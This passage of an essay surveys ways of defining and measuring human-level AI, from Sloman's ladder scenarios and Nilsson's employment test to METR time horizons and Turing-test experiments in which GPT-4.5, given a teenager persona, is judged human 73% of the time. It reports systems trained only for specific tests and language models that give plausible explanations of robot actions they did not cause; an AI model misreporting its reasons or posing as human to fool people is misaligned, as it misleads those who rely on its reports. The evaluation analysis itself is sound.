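Sloman thought that a total ordering of the scenarios would be much harder to justify than a partial one. To see why, let C(s) be the set of competences that scenario s requires. Scenario s is no more demanding than scenario t if t requires everything that s does:

C(s) ⊆ C(t)

By this rule, simply fetching the box ranks below both moving the ladder sideways and explaining the climb. Neither of those two tasks ranks above the other, since a robot could do either without being able to do the other. Explaining the reason for moving the ladder ranks above both. The rule doesn't capture everything Sloman meant by difficulty, because some competences are much harder to build than others.

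Sloman and colleagues proposed arranging many scenarios in a network. Researchers would start with detailed scripts for tasks far beyond current robots, then work back through easier versions until they reached something almost achievable. A cup and saucer could appear in scripts about loading a dishwasher, giving a baby some milk, or painting a picture of the cup. Sloman and colleagues contrasted this with the usual practice of improving an existing system's score on a fixed benchmark, which may not lead towards the distant goal. Vision programs, for example, were getting better at recognising faces and vehicles without perceiving any spatial structure.

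Most people found it hard to write the distant scripts in enough detail, so Sloman and colleagues devised a grid to help. The first dimension lists kinds of things, such as inert objects, moving objects and intelligent beings. The second lists what an agent can do with them, such as perceiving, acting on or thinking about them. The third is difficulty. Combining "thinking about" with "intelligent beings" might suggest a script in which the child works out what its grandmother would like for her birthday.

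A project specified this way can still give a funding agency numbers. Sloman imagined 200 scenarios in rough order of sophistication, with points for completing various groups of them. The project might promise 10 points after one year, 40 after three, 60 after five and 200 after ten.

A total like this doesn't show which steps a robot completed, which is what people most need to know. Suppose each step of the ladder example is worth one point. Robot A fetches the box, moves the ladder sideways, drags it across the room and builds one from parts. Robot B can't climb, but it explains the goal, judges whether a ladder is safe, predicts the effect of moving the foot and explains the danger of loose rungs. Both score 4. The list of completed steps shows that someone who wants the box needs robot A, but should check the rungs first, because nothing on it suggests that A would refuse to climb a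 dangerous ladder.

### Requirements and designs

The scenarios are part of a more general method of comparing minds. Sloman distinguished "niche space", the possible sets of requirements, from "design space", the possible designs for meeting them. A scenario adds a requirement to a niche, and researchers can then ask which designs would meet it. Usually several will, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

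Humans of different ages occupy different places in these spaces, as do other animals and machines. Sloman's list of beings that might have different sorts of consciousness includes a bee, a boa constrictor, a human baby, a baseball fan, people with brain damage and various robots. He also imagined a mathematician without a body, who would get excited when a proof was nearly complete and anxious when it began to look flawed, but would never have toothache. It would fail every step that involves climbing the ladder, but calling it "below human level" for that reason would mean judging it by requirements its designers never meant it to meet.

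In 1984 Sloman argued that the space of possible minds has many discontinuities, so it is neither a continuum nor a simple division between things with minds and things without them. His later work on evolution supports this. According to *Interacting Trajectories in Design Space and Niche Space* (2000), there is generally no unique answer to whether a change makes a species fitter, because a new variant is better in some respects and worse in others.

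The method is hard to apply, partly because researchers, as Sloman acknowledged, lack a good vocabulary for describing requirements and designs. Sloman also pointed out in *Can we design a mind* that to state the requirements for an organism, we need to know what opportunities for action its environment offers, but these depend partly on how the organism works. For example, a ladder gives a child a way up but is just an obstacle to a robot on wheels.

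### What "robust" and "flexible" leave out

In 2007, while preparing a talk about research roadmaps, Sloman noticed that people who set goals for robots kept using words such as "robust", "flexible" and "autonomous". He thought the meanings of these words were obscure, although nobody explained them because everyone seemed to understand them. He argued that researchers had to analyse the words before using them to state requirements, especially for publicly funded projects.

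Words such as "robust" and "flexible" don't specify anything until someone names a task and the circumstances. A lawnmower may be robust because it survives hitting stones, and a bridge because it withstands high winds. A "robust" ladder-climbing robot might cope with dim light, a missing rung, or a child who bumps into it. It could cope with any one of these and fail at the other two. "Flexible" might mean that the robot can stand on a chair when there is no ladder, or that it can stop fetching a box and answer the door.

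A more useful requirement would be that the robot fetch the box at least nine times out of ten when the only light comes from the hallway. This specifies a task, a condition and a threshold, which "robust" and "human-level" leave out.

### A map from birth to adulthood

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) used scenarios on a larger scale in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which grew out of a 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee. They thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to develop a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI, so they wanted a rough map that groups with different methods could share.

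The map is a square with a measure of child development along each of two sides. One side has Piaget's four stages, from the infant's perception and movement to the adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other has three ideas from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children get from other people. His ideas were that children turn speech into silent thought, do things with help that they couldn't yet do alone, and inherit tools such as books and calculators. Birth is in one corner and "full human-level intelligence" is in the opposite one.

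For Adams and colleagues, a scenario is a whole environment with many tasks in it, where Sloman's is a single episode. They announce seven and describe six under separate headings:

- learning to play unfamiliar video games
- attending a preschool, as a robot or in a virtual world
- working through a school reading curriculum
- understanding stories and scenes, and retelling them in another form
- attending a real high school class as a character on a screen
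- making coffee in a stranger's house

The seventh is presumably a test based on human jobs, which appears on the map near the adult corner.

The coffee test comes from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that any robot would ever pass it. The robot must knock on the door of a house it has never seen, explain itself, find the kitchen, make coffee the way the householder likes it and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. It must also respond sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door. Adams and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week of practice.

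The competences deliberately have no fixed order, because some groups begin with perception and movement and others with language and reasoning. This choice was wise, since a roadmap that put perception and movement first would have had no place for language models.

Adams and colleagues' measure of progress is less convincing. They list 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning, emotion and quantitative skills. If a system performed well on tasks covering half of the areas in several scenarios, its makers could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were "almost there". But a system that did well in every area except memory would cover 13 of the 14, or about 93%. It could count as almost there even if, like H.M., it forgot each day's events by the next morning. They admit that their map provides no precise measure of progress.

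The map also has only one endpoint, although people develop different abilities as they grow up. A cook and a mathematician, for example, are both adults, and neither is at an earlier stage of becoming the other.

### Training for the test

A company could train a robot on each of the ladder's 13 steps separately, which would give it 13 unconnected skills. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement" approach, after a programming instruction that selects one piece of code from many. The system recognises which test it has been given and runs the program for that test.

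Sloman anticipated the problem and required the robot to produce a large set of scenarios without its makers having programmed or trained it for each one. This is a good rule, but a tester can't check it just by watching the robot, because it concerns the robot's history. Like McCarthy's challenge to build a robot baby "honestly", it requires the makers to disclose how they prepared the robot.

Varying the tests makes cheating harder even when the makers disclose nothing. Suppose a tester can make ten independent changes to the ladder scene, such as loosening a rung, wetting the floor or painting the ladder. These changes have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. A company could easily train a robot on each change separately, but training it on every combination would take much more work, and the tester could always add another change. Adams and colleagues recommend testing a system in an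 arbitrary preschool, rather than one its makers know about in advance. Sloman and colleagues wanted many research groups to contribute scenarios, so that no group could choose only tests that suited its own robot.

Meta-scenarios help too, but less than they did in 2002. A company can now attach a language model to almost any robot, and the model will give a sensible explanation of the robot's actions even when something else caused them. A tester should therefore check the explanation against the robot's behaviour. If the robot says it won't climb because the rungs are loose, the tester can glue them and ask again, and if it still refuses, it had some other reason.

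Sloman doesn't say how often the robot has to succeed. He asks several times what counts as a "sensible" answer but never settles it. Testers could do so by having people judge the answers without knowing which came from the robot and which from a child. They would then have to decide which children to use. Two-year-olds and five-year-olds differ enormously, and some of the steps would be hard for both. Sloman wonders how many adults could explain why moving the foot of the ladder lowers the top.

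### A list with no end

Sloman accepted that however many scenarios researchers write, somebody can think of another. He wrote that his project had no definite endpoint, unlike getting a person to the Moon and back or proving Fermat's last theorem. He compared it to curing cancer, which is many problems, some of which doctors have already solved.

This answer is reasonable for a research programme, since doctors can make progress against cancer without agreeing on what would count as finishing. A company that wanted to announce success would have to choose a finite list of scenarios and say that it had completed them. That claim would be clearer than "human-level" and much more modest.

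The choice of a child also depends on Sloman's purpose. He described the project as primarily scientific and chose practical tasks mainly because working on them would teach researchers about minds. Someone who wanted a household helper would choose a different model, since the helper might have to carry hot tea or climb ladders, which most people would not want a four-year-old to do. The method works for any set of requirements, though, and a hospital could use it to write scripts about lifting patients.

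### What robots can do so far

Sloman suggested that a demanding target for 15 to 20 years would be a robot that could find its way around a typical home, boil a kettle, fold clothes and carry a tray of tea up and down stairs. It would know what it was doing and why, be able to discuss alternatives, and take account of what another person could or couldn't see. He was circulating the proposal in 2004, which puts the deadline between 2019 and 2024.

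Robots have now shown many of these abilities separately. In 2024 a four-legged robot at ETH Zurich climbed ladders using hooked feet. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket in homes they had not seen in training. That November, it reported that its robots had improved with practice at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and had more than doubled their working speed on some of the hardest tasks. Sloman's last ladder step requires the same kind of improvement in a different skill.

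Machines have also made progress on the meta-scenarios. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, writes out its reasoning in ordinary language as it works, for example while sorting laundry by colour. The language models of 2026 can easily answer Sloman's questions about ladders, including the one about friction that he thought too hard for a child.

Robot demonstrations can mislead if a company doesn't say how much help the robot had. When 1X began taking orders for its household robot, Neo, in October 2025, it planned to have human operators remotely guide it through chores it hadn't learned. The coffee test forbids physical help but has no explicit rule about remote operators, and Sloman's ladder scripts don't mention outside help.

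These achievements also belong to different machines, but Sloman wanted one machine to combine them. The loose rungs in his scenario show why this matters. A language model can state that loose rungs are dangerous, but a rung can be loose without looking loose, so the robot has to push on it, detect the movement, work out what this means for its plan and stop. A tester could check for this with two identical-looking ladders, only one of which has loose rungs.

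## Paid work as the target

Sloman's list of scenarios has no end, and nobody can predict everything the owner of McCarthy's robot servant might ask for. Jobs are easier to list because employers advertise them and governments count them. Some have an exam or licence that shows whether a person can do them, and a wage is evidence that somebody wants the work done.

### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson of Stanford University, one of the field's early leaders, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs the programs did acceptably.

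Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, an online service for job seekers. His lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), showed students 22 of the service's more than 1,500 job titles, including dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer and marriage counsellor. The Foresight Institute, which quotes the 2005 proposal at length, says that the job of housekeeping cleaner already covers everything in the coffee test.

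He expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those things.

Suppose a machine can work as a programmer, a proofreader, a paralegal and a financial examiner, but can't do the other 18 jobs on the slide. It scores 4 out of 22, or about 18%. Every job counts equally, so learning to work as a retail salesperson would add about 4.5 percentage points, the same as learning to work as a geographer. This is odd because the United States employs millions of retail salespeople and fewer than two thousand geographers.

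Scoring whole jobs also hides partial progress. A machine that could do nine-tenths of the work in every job might score zero if no employer would accept, for example, a receptionist that answers every call but can't sign for a parcel.

The word "acceptably" needs a threshold. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) suggests setting a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. Officials have already decided what counts as good enough in these exams, but they decided it for people. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that those who design tests for humans assume that everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. For example, a driving examiner assumes, without asking, that the candidate knows a child may run into the road after a ball.

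Nilsson later relaxed the test so that machines only had to be able to automate a job, whether or not any employer had used them to do it. The result therefore doesn't depend on wages, laws or customers' tastes.

### One system or fifteen hundred

Nilsson argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than 1,500 programs with one job each. The systems would begin with a minimal but extensive set of abilities, including the ability to improve by learning. Adams and colleagues adopted this as the goal of their roadmap.

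His scoring rule doesn't require such a system, though. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best special-purpose programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most others, and it might not be able to apply what it learned in one field to another. If engineers added a program for every title in the Job Bank, the kludge would score 100% but might still be unable to learn a job that wasn't on the list.

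Testers could check for educability by inventing a job after the makers had delivered the machine. They could give the machine the training a new employee gets, then measure how long it took to do the job acceptably. This test would be closer to Nilsson's purpose than his own score, and much harder to prepare for.

### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft agreement

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This resembles Nilsson's target but is stricter, because it requires systems to outperform humans rather than do their jobs "acceptably". A machine that did every job as well as people do would score 100% on Nilsson's employment test but would not be AGI under the charter's definition.

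"Most" makes the definition easier to meet, but it can be measured in several ways. A town might have 20 programmers and lawyers who earn $150,000 each, and 80 shop and care home workers who earn $30,000 each. The programmers and lawyers would then earn $3 million of the town's $5.4 million in wages, or about 56%. A system that outperformed all of them but none of the other workers would have mastered most of the town's work as measured by pay, but only 20% as measured by number of workers.

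For several years, the meaning of AGI affected who could use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft invested in the company in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" products. Under their agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) followed the clause through its later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

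The wording of OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test the year before. They would count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. That is much easier to check, but it measures profit rather than how much human work AI can do. A company can make $100 billion by selling one very popular product, as Apple does with phones, without automating most people's work. And a system that could do everyone's job might earn little if competitors sold the same thing cheaply.

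In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified the claim. The panel could settle a dispute, but its members would still need criteria for AGI. The agreement also limited the models Microsoft could build with OpenAI's technology before AGI, based on computing power, which engineers can measure without a panel.

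The terms changed again on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that other companies may now have one too. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, which seems right. The companies had tried a profit figure and a panel before settling on dates, which are precise but don't depend on what the technology can do.

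When Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" that September, someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A company can be less strict about the definition once no payment depends on it. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

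### Every task or every occupation

Small differences in wording can change researchers' forecasts by decades. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts and elsewhere surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked two groups of these researchers different questions about machines taking over work, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

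One question defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. The other question was about "full automation of labor", when machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave an even chance of that by 2116.

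The 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. If anything, full automation of occupations should come first, because some tasks belong to no occupation. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people picture a surgeon or a teacher, with all the responsibility of the job, while "task" suggested something small. The second group also answered questions about particular occupations first, including one that they expected to be among the last to be automated.

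These answers show what researchers thought in 2023, and such opinions can change quickly. A year earlier, the answers to the same questions were 2060 and 2164.

The survey told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. It also asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The words "more cheaply" limit the target to AI that costs less than human workers, a condition that Nilsson and OpenAI did not set.

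Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used another variant in their questionnaire for AI experts, describing a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Taken literally, this is a very low standard, because a typical human has no training in dentistry or most other professions. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of each profession.

We can compare the definitions by applying them to a hypothetical machine that can do every existing job well enough to keep it, but does each one slightly worse than the average employee and at twice the cost.

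| Definition | Amount of work | Standard | Cost | Result for this machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | Scored as a fraction of jobs | Acceptable | Not stated | Scores 100% |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human | Not stated | Passes only if the typical human is untrained |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not stated | Fails |
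| Grace and colleagues, first question | Every task | Better than human workers | Lower than theirs | Fails |
| Grace and colleagues, second question | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Lower than theirs | Fails |

The machine would cause enormous changes if its price halved, yet three of the five definitions would still exclude it.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a much smaller part of paid work and specifies exactly what it measures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. The time horizon indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long the system takes to do them. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

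METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and mostly attended highly ranked universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4).

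Next, the AI attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. One simple way to write such a curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%.

METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. If k were 1, GPT-5 would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 34 minutes and 20% of those that take about nine hours. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute and a half. Employers often care about that kind of reliability, since few would keep a bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong. But METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them reliably.

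A model with a 50% success rate overall may succeed much more often on some tasks than on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wanted to use it would need to know which tasks were in each group, and they can't learn that from the horizon alone.

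*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results for November 2026. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

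METR specifies everything that "human-level" omits: who the people are, what they do, under what conditions, how the results are combined and what success rate is used. But no particular horizon counts as human-level, so the measure doesn't define when the goal has been reached. METR gives several reasons why a system with an eight-hour horizon can't automate every job, even though eight hours is a full working day.

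METR's workers come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. A programmer who has maintained the same software for ten years might finish in 20 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours. The tasks are mostly about software, and METR expects time horizons for other kinds of work to vary enormously. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that no program can grade. AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

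The November update tested some of this messier work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures may not last. But a METR researcher who programmed quickly and never designed a useful evaluation would have trouble keeping their job.

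### How much the choice of tasks matters

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long these take humans instead of measuring it.

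If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from that 12-hour estimate, the best models would have reached about 68 hours by November, but METR reported 27. The new tasks probably explain some of the difference, and the width of the interval could explain the rest. After an earlier change of tasks, METR (2026) said the work had shown how important it is to define the range of tasks it wants to measure.

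The horizons also depend on how long the tasks take people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about these times. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon would become about four hours or 23. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's measure is therefore better evidence of progress than of how a model compares with a person.

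In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from the models' scores on another index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

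This criticism is fair to make of anyone who treats a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary office work. It does less damage to METR's measurements, because Naam's comparison uses extrapolated figures and METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. A model can do well on self-contained programming tasks and badly on a company's messy internal projects, and both results are about paid work.

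### Work that nobody pays for

The economist Arthur Pigou noticed that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper, because she then does the same work without a wage. Similarly, a target based on paid work would no longer require a machine to do her work after the marriage. It would also exclude other unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children or caring for a parent with dementia.

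Leaving out unpaid work matters less than it seems to for Nilsson's test, because somebody is usually paid to do similar work. Home health aide is one of his 22 jobs, and a machine that could do it would have most of the skills an unpaid carer needs. The omission matters more for a definition that requires only "most" work, because a company could meet that definition with a system that can't do care work at all.

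Finding a toy in a box, which a two-year-old can do, is not a paid job. Jobs include such abilities indirectly, since a hand packer has to find things and pick them up, but testers who concentrate on what employers pay highly for can easily overlook what everyone can do. The psychologist Art Graesser notes that evaluations of AI typically use tasks that adults do at work. A chart in Nilsson's slides, credited to Peter Hart, illustrates the point by showing AI's progress as an age, which goes from a 40-year-old diagnostician to a 20-year-old hot-rod driver and then, at some unknown date, to a ten-year-old child.

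Play is harder to fit into a target based on paid work. Children learn a great deal from it, as Sloman and colleagues observed of water and mud, but employers pay for what someone has learned, not for the play itself. The target can reasonably leave play out if its purpose is to predict what will happen to jobs, but a scientist who wants to understand minds would then be missing one of the main things to explain.

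### When the jobs change

Nilsson pointed out that many of today's jobs will disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. Suppose a list has 100 jobs and machines learn to do 30 of them. Employers stop hiring people for those 30, and 30 new jobs appear that machines can't do yet. If officials update the list, the machines' score falls from 30% to zero, although they can still do everything they could before. If nobody updates it, the score stays at 30% but includes jobs that employers no longer hire people to do. Anyone who uses the employment test therefore has to give the date of the list.

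OpenAI's wording, "most economically valuable work," has a similar problem if value is measured in money. When machines make a kind of work very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it. A system could therefore automate one expensive profession after another, and most spending could still go to work it can't do.

New technology can also remove a job without doing it the way a person did. Davis argues that it often transforms the whole process, so comparing a machine's abilities with a person's may be no guide to how useful the machine will be. For example, Nilsson's list includes the job of dishwasher. Dishwashing machines took over most of the scrubbing decades ago, though they can't clear a table or notice a chipped plate and would fail any exam for the human job.

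### A workforce, not a worker

Nilsson said that humans do all of the jobs on his list, which is true of humans collectively, but no paralegal also repairs small engines, assembles machines and counsels couples. The patchwork reading of "human-level" lets a machine match a different person at each competence, even a toddler at proofreading. Nilsson's standard is stricter because the machine must match, for each job, someone who does it acceptably.

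MIRI concedes that this is a bit "unfair", because probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. It adds that many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them, given a lifetime to train for each. An AGI could presumably learn the jobs much faster, because it would think more quickly and have a near-perfect memory. This defence changes the standard from what a person can do to what a person could learn to do in hundreds of lifetimes.

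That may not matter to an economist. Companies employ groups of specialists, so someone who wants to know whether machines could replace a company's staff should compare the machines with the whole group. But a machine could do only one of the listed jobs as well as a competent adult and still score less than 5% on Nilsson's slide, as would nearly every human. Some later tests avoid this problem by comparing the machine with one well-educated adult.

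## Comparing a machine with one person

Nilsson's employment test compares a machine with a whole workforce, but an older approach compares it with a single person. Turing proposed the most famous such comparison in 1950. In 2026 Chen and colleagues used the limits of individual people to argue that AI had already reached the human level.

### The imitation game

Turing began with a party game for three people. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, who sit apart from the interrogator, and has to say which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's place.

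The men's results therefore set the standard. If men fool the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, a machine that also does so in 30 has matched them, even though the interrogator caught it in the other 70.

Turing meant this question to replace "Can machines think?" He wrote that if "think" were defined by how people commonly use the word, the answer would depend on something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. The game doesn't require a definition of thinking, because people who disagree about the definition can still count the interrogator's mistakes. It also doesn't require a fixed list of skills, since the interrogator may ask for a poem, a sum or a chess move.

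Testers now usually run a simpler version, in which a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

### Hayes and Ford's objections

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford argued that their field should stop treating the test as a goal. Several of their objections concern the people who take part in it, about whom Turing specified almost nothing.

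The result of the game depends on how much the judge knows. Hayes and Ford cite research by the linguist Robin Lakoff, who found that American women tended to use more colour words than men. A woman might distinguish crimson from scarlet where a man would call both red. A judge who knew this could look out for it, so a successful impostor would have to know it too. Each new difference that researchers discover adds to what the impostor must know, so the game has no stable endpoint.

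Judges' expectations also change. When the chatbot ELIZA appeared in the 1960s, some people found its conversation quite human. By the 1990s, judges in the Loebner competition, a yearly Turing test, instantly recognised similar programs as machines. Some also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

The human competitor matters just as much. A machine wins only when the judge mistakes the human for the machine, so its score could improve without any change to the machine if the organisers recruited less convincing people. The machine also has to hide any abilities that people lack. One Loebner winner deliberately mistyped words and corrected them at human speed. Hayes and Ford complained that the test called for "an artificial con artist" instead of an artificial intelligence.

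They added that half of humanity would fail, because one of the two players must always lose. That doesn't quite follow, because if everyone were equally convincing, everyone would win half the time and nobody would be below average. But people differ, so many would fall short. S.A. and G.S., the two people with aphasia, would probably lose almost every written game.

Hayes and Ford had two objections to the game as an experiment. It is designed to find no difference between the players, and a judge who finds none may not have looked hard enough. It also can't measure partial progress, because a player who is unconvincing in a tenth of what they say will nearly always lose.

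They made the test sound harder than Turing had by writing that he wanted a machine to succeed 70% of the time. In fact, he predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. A machine could fulfil that prediction by fooling people 30% of the time.

In their broadest argument, Hayes and Ford compare AI with flight. Early designers gave their machines beaks, feathers and flapping wings, which was sensible when nobody knew how birds flew. The Wright brothers succeeded by treating lift, power and stability as separate problems and solving each in whatever way worked. Aeroplanes now fly far faster than any bird, but they can't land on a branch, so they would fail a Turing test for flight. Hayes and Ford thought that useful programs were likewise valuable because they differed from people,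 who are already plentiful.

This is a good reason not to choose imitation as the target for a robot servant or a medical program. It doesn't apply when the question is whether a machine can pass for a person, as it might be for a bank worried about fraud.

### The GPT-4.5 experiment

Hayes and Ford thought the test so hard that nobody would take seriously a researcher who aimed to pass it soon. Language models have since made that goal plausible. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that the most successful version of OpenAI's GPT-4 convinced interrogators it was human in 49.7% of games. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54% in a controlled experiment with five-minute conversations. In both experiments, interrogators took about a third of the real people for machines.

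Those interrogators talked to one player at a time. A game with two players at once should be harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. Jones and Bergen announced the results of such an experiment in March 2025 and published them in a journal the following year as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). The players were 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

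Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. A typical game had only eight messages.

The researchers gave some models basic instructions, which explained the game and told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. Others also got a persona to play, that of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI system as the human across 1,023 games.

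| System | Students | Prolific | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who guessed at random would choose the machine as the human half the time. ELIZA's low score shows that they weren't all guessing, which partly answers the complaint about experiments designed to find nothing. Interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more than half the time, so they did detect a difference between it and the real people but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

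Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 people from Prolific and 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Its successor, GPT-5, won 59% of its games with the same persona, LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

### Which human the machine played

GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the persona as without it. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona by trying five sets of instructions on seven models and keeping the one that worked best. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

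The researchers argue that needing instructions doesn't undermine the result, since every program needs some, and engineers could train the same behaviour into a model. This is reasonable if the question is whether a machine can pass for a human, but the instructions also determine which human it has to pass for.

A shy teenager is a fairly easy part for a language model because people expect one to give short answers, make mistakes and know little about chemistry. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, they tended to be right. So a model playing a learned professor might do worse by answering well, like the woman Loebner judges mistook for a machine because her paragraphs were so good. And passing as a teenager in a five-minute conversation with a stranger doesn't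 show that a model could convince a surgeon that it was one too.

Earlier programmers used the same trick with the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that his age and foreignness would excuse its odd answers. In 2014 it convinced about a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human.

GPT-4.5 played an introverted 19-year-old, but the part didn't have to resemble the human competitors. The students averaged about 21 years old and the Prolific participants about 39, yet GPT-4.5 did at least as well against the older group. Jones and Bergen explain that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. They suggest that the real people might have equalled GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play the same part.

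Unlike most claims about "human-level" AI, this experiment has a clear reference group, conditions and threshold. The interrogators decided which abilities to test, and mostly chose to chat. The people who competed against GPT-4.5 won only 27% of their games, but it would be absurd to conclude that they were below human level.

### The argument that AI is already there

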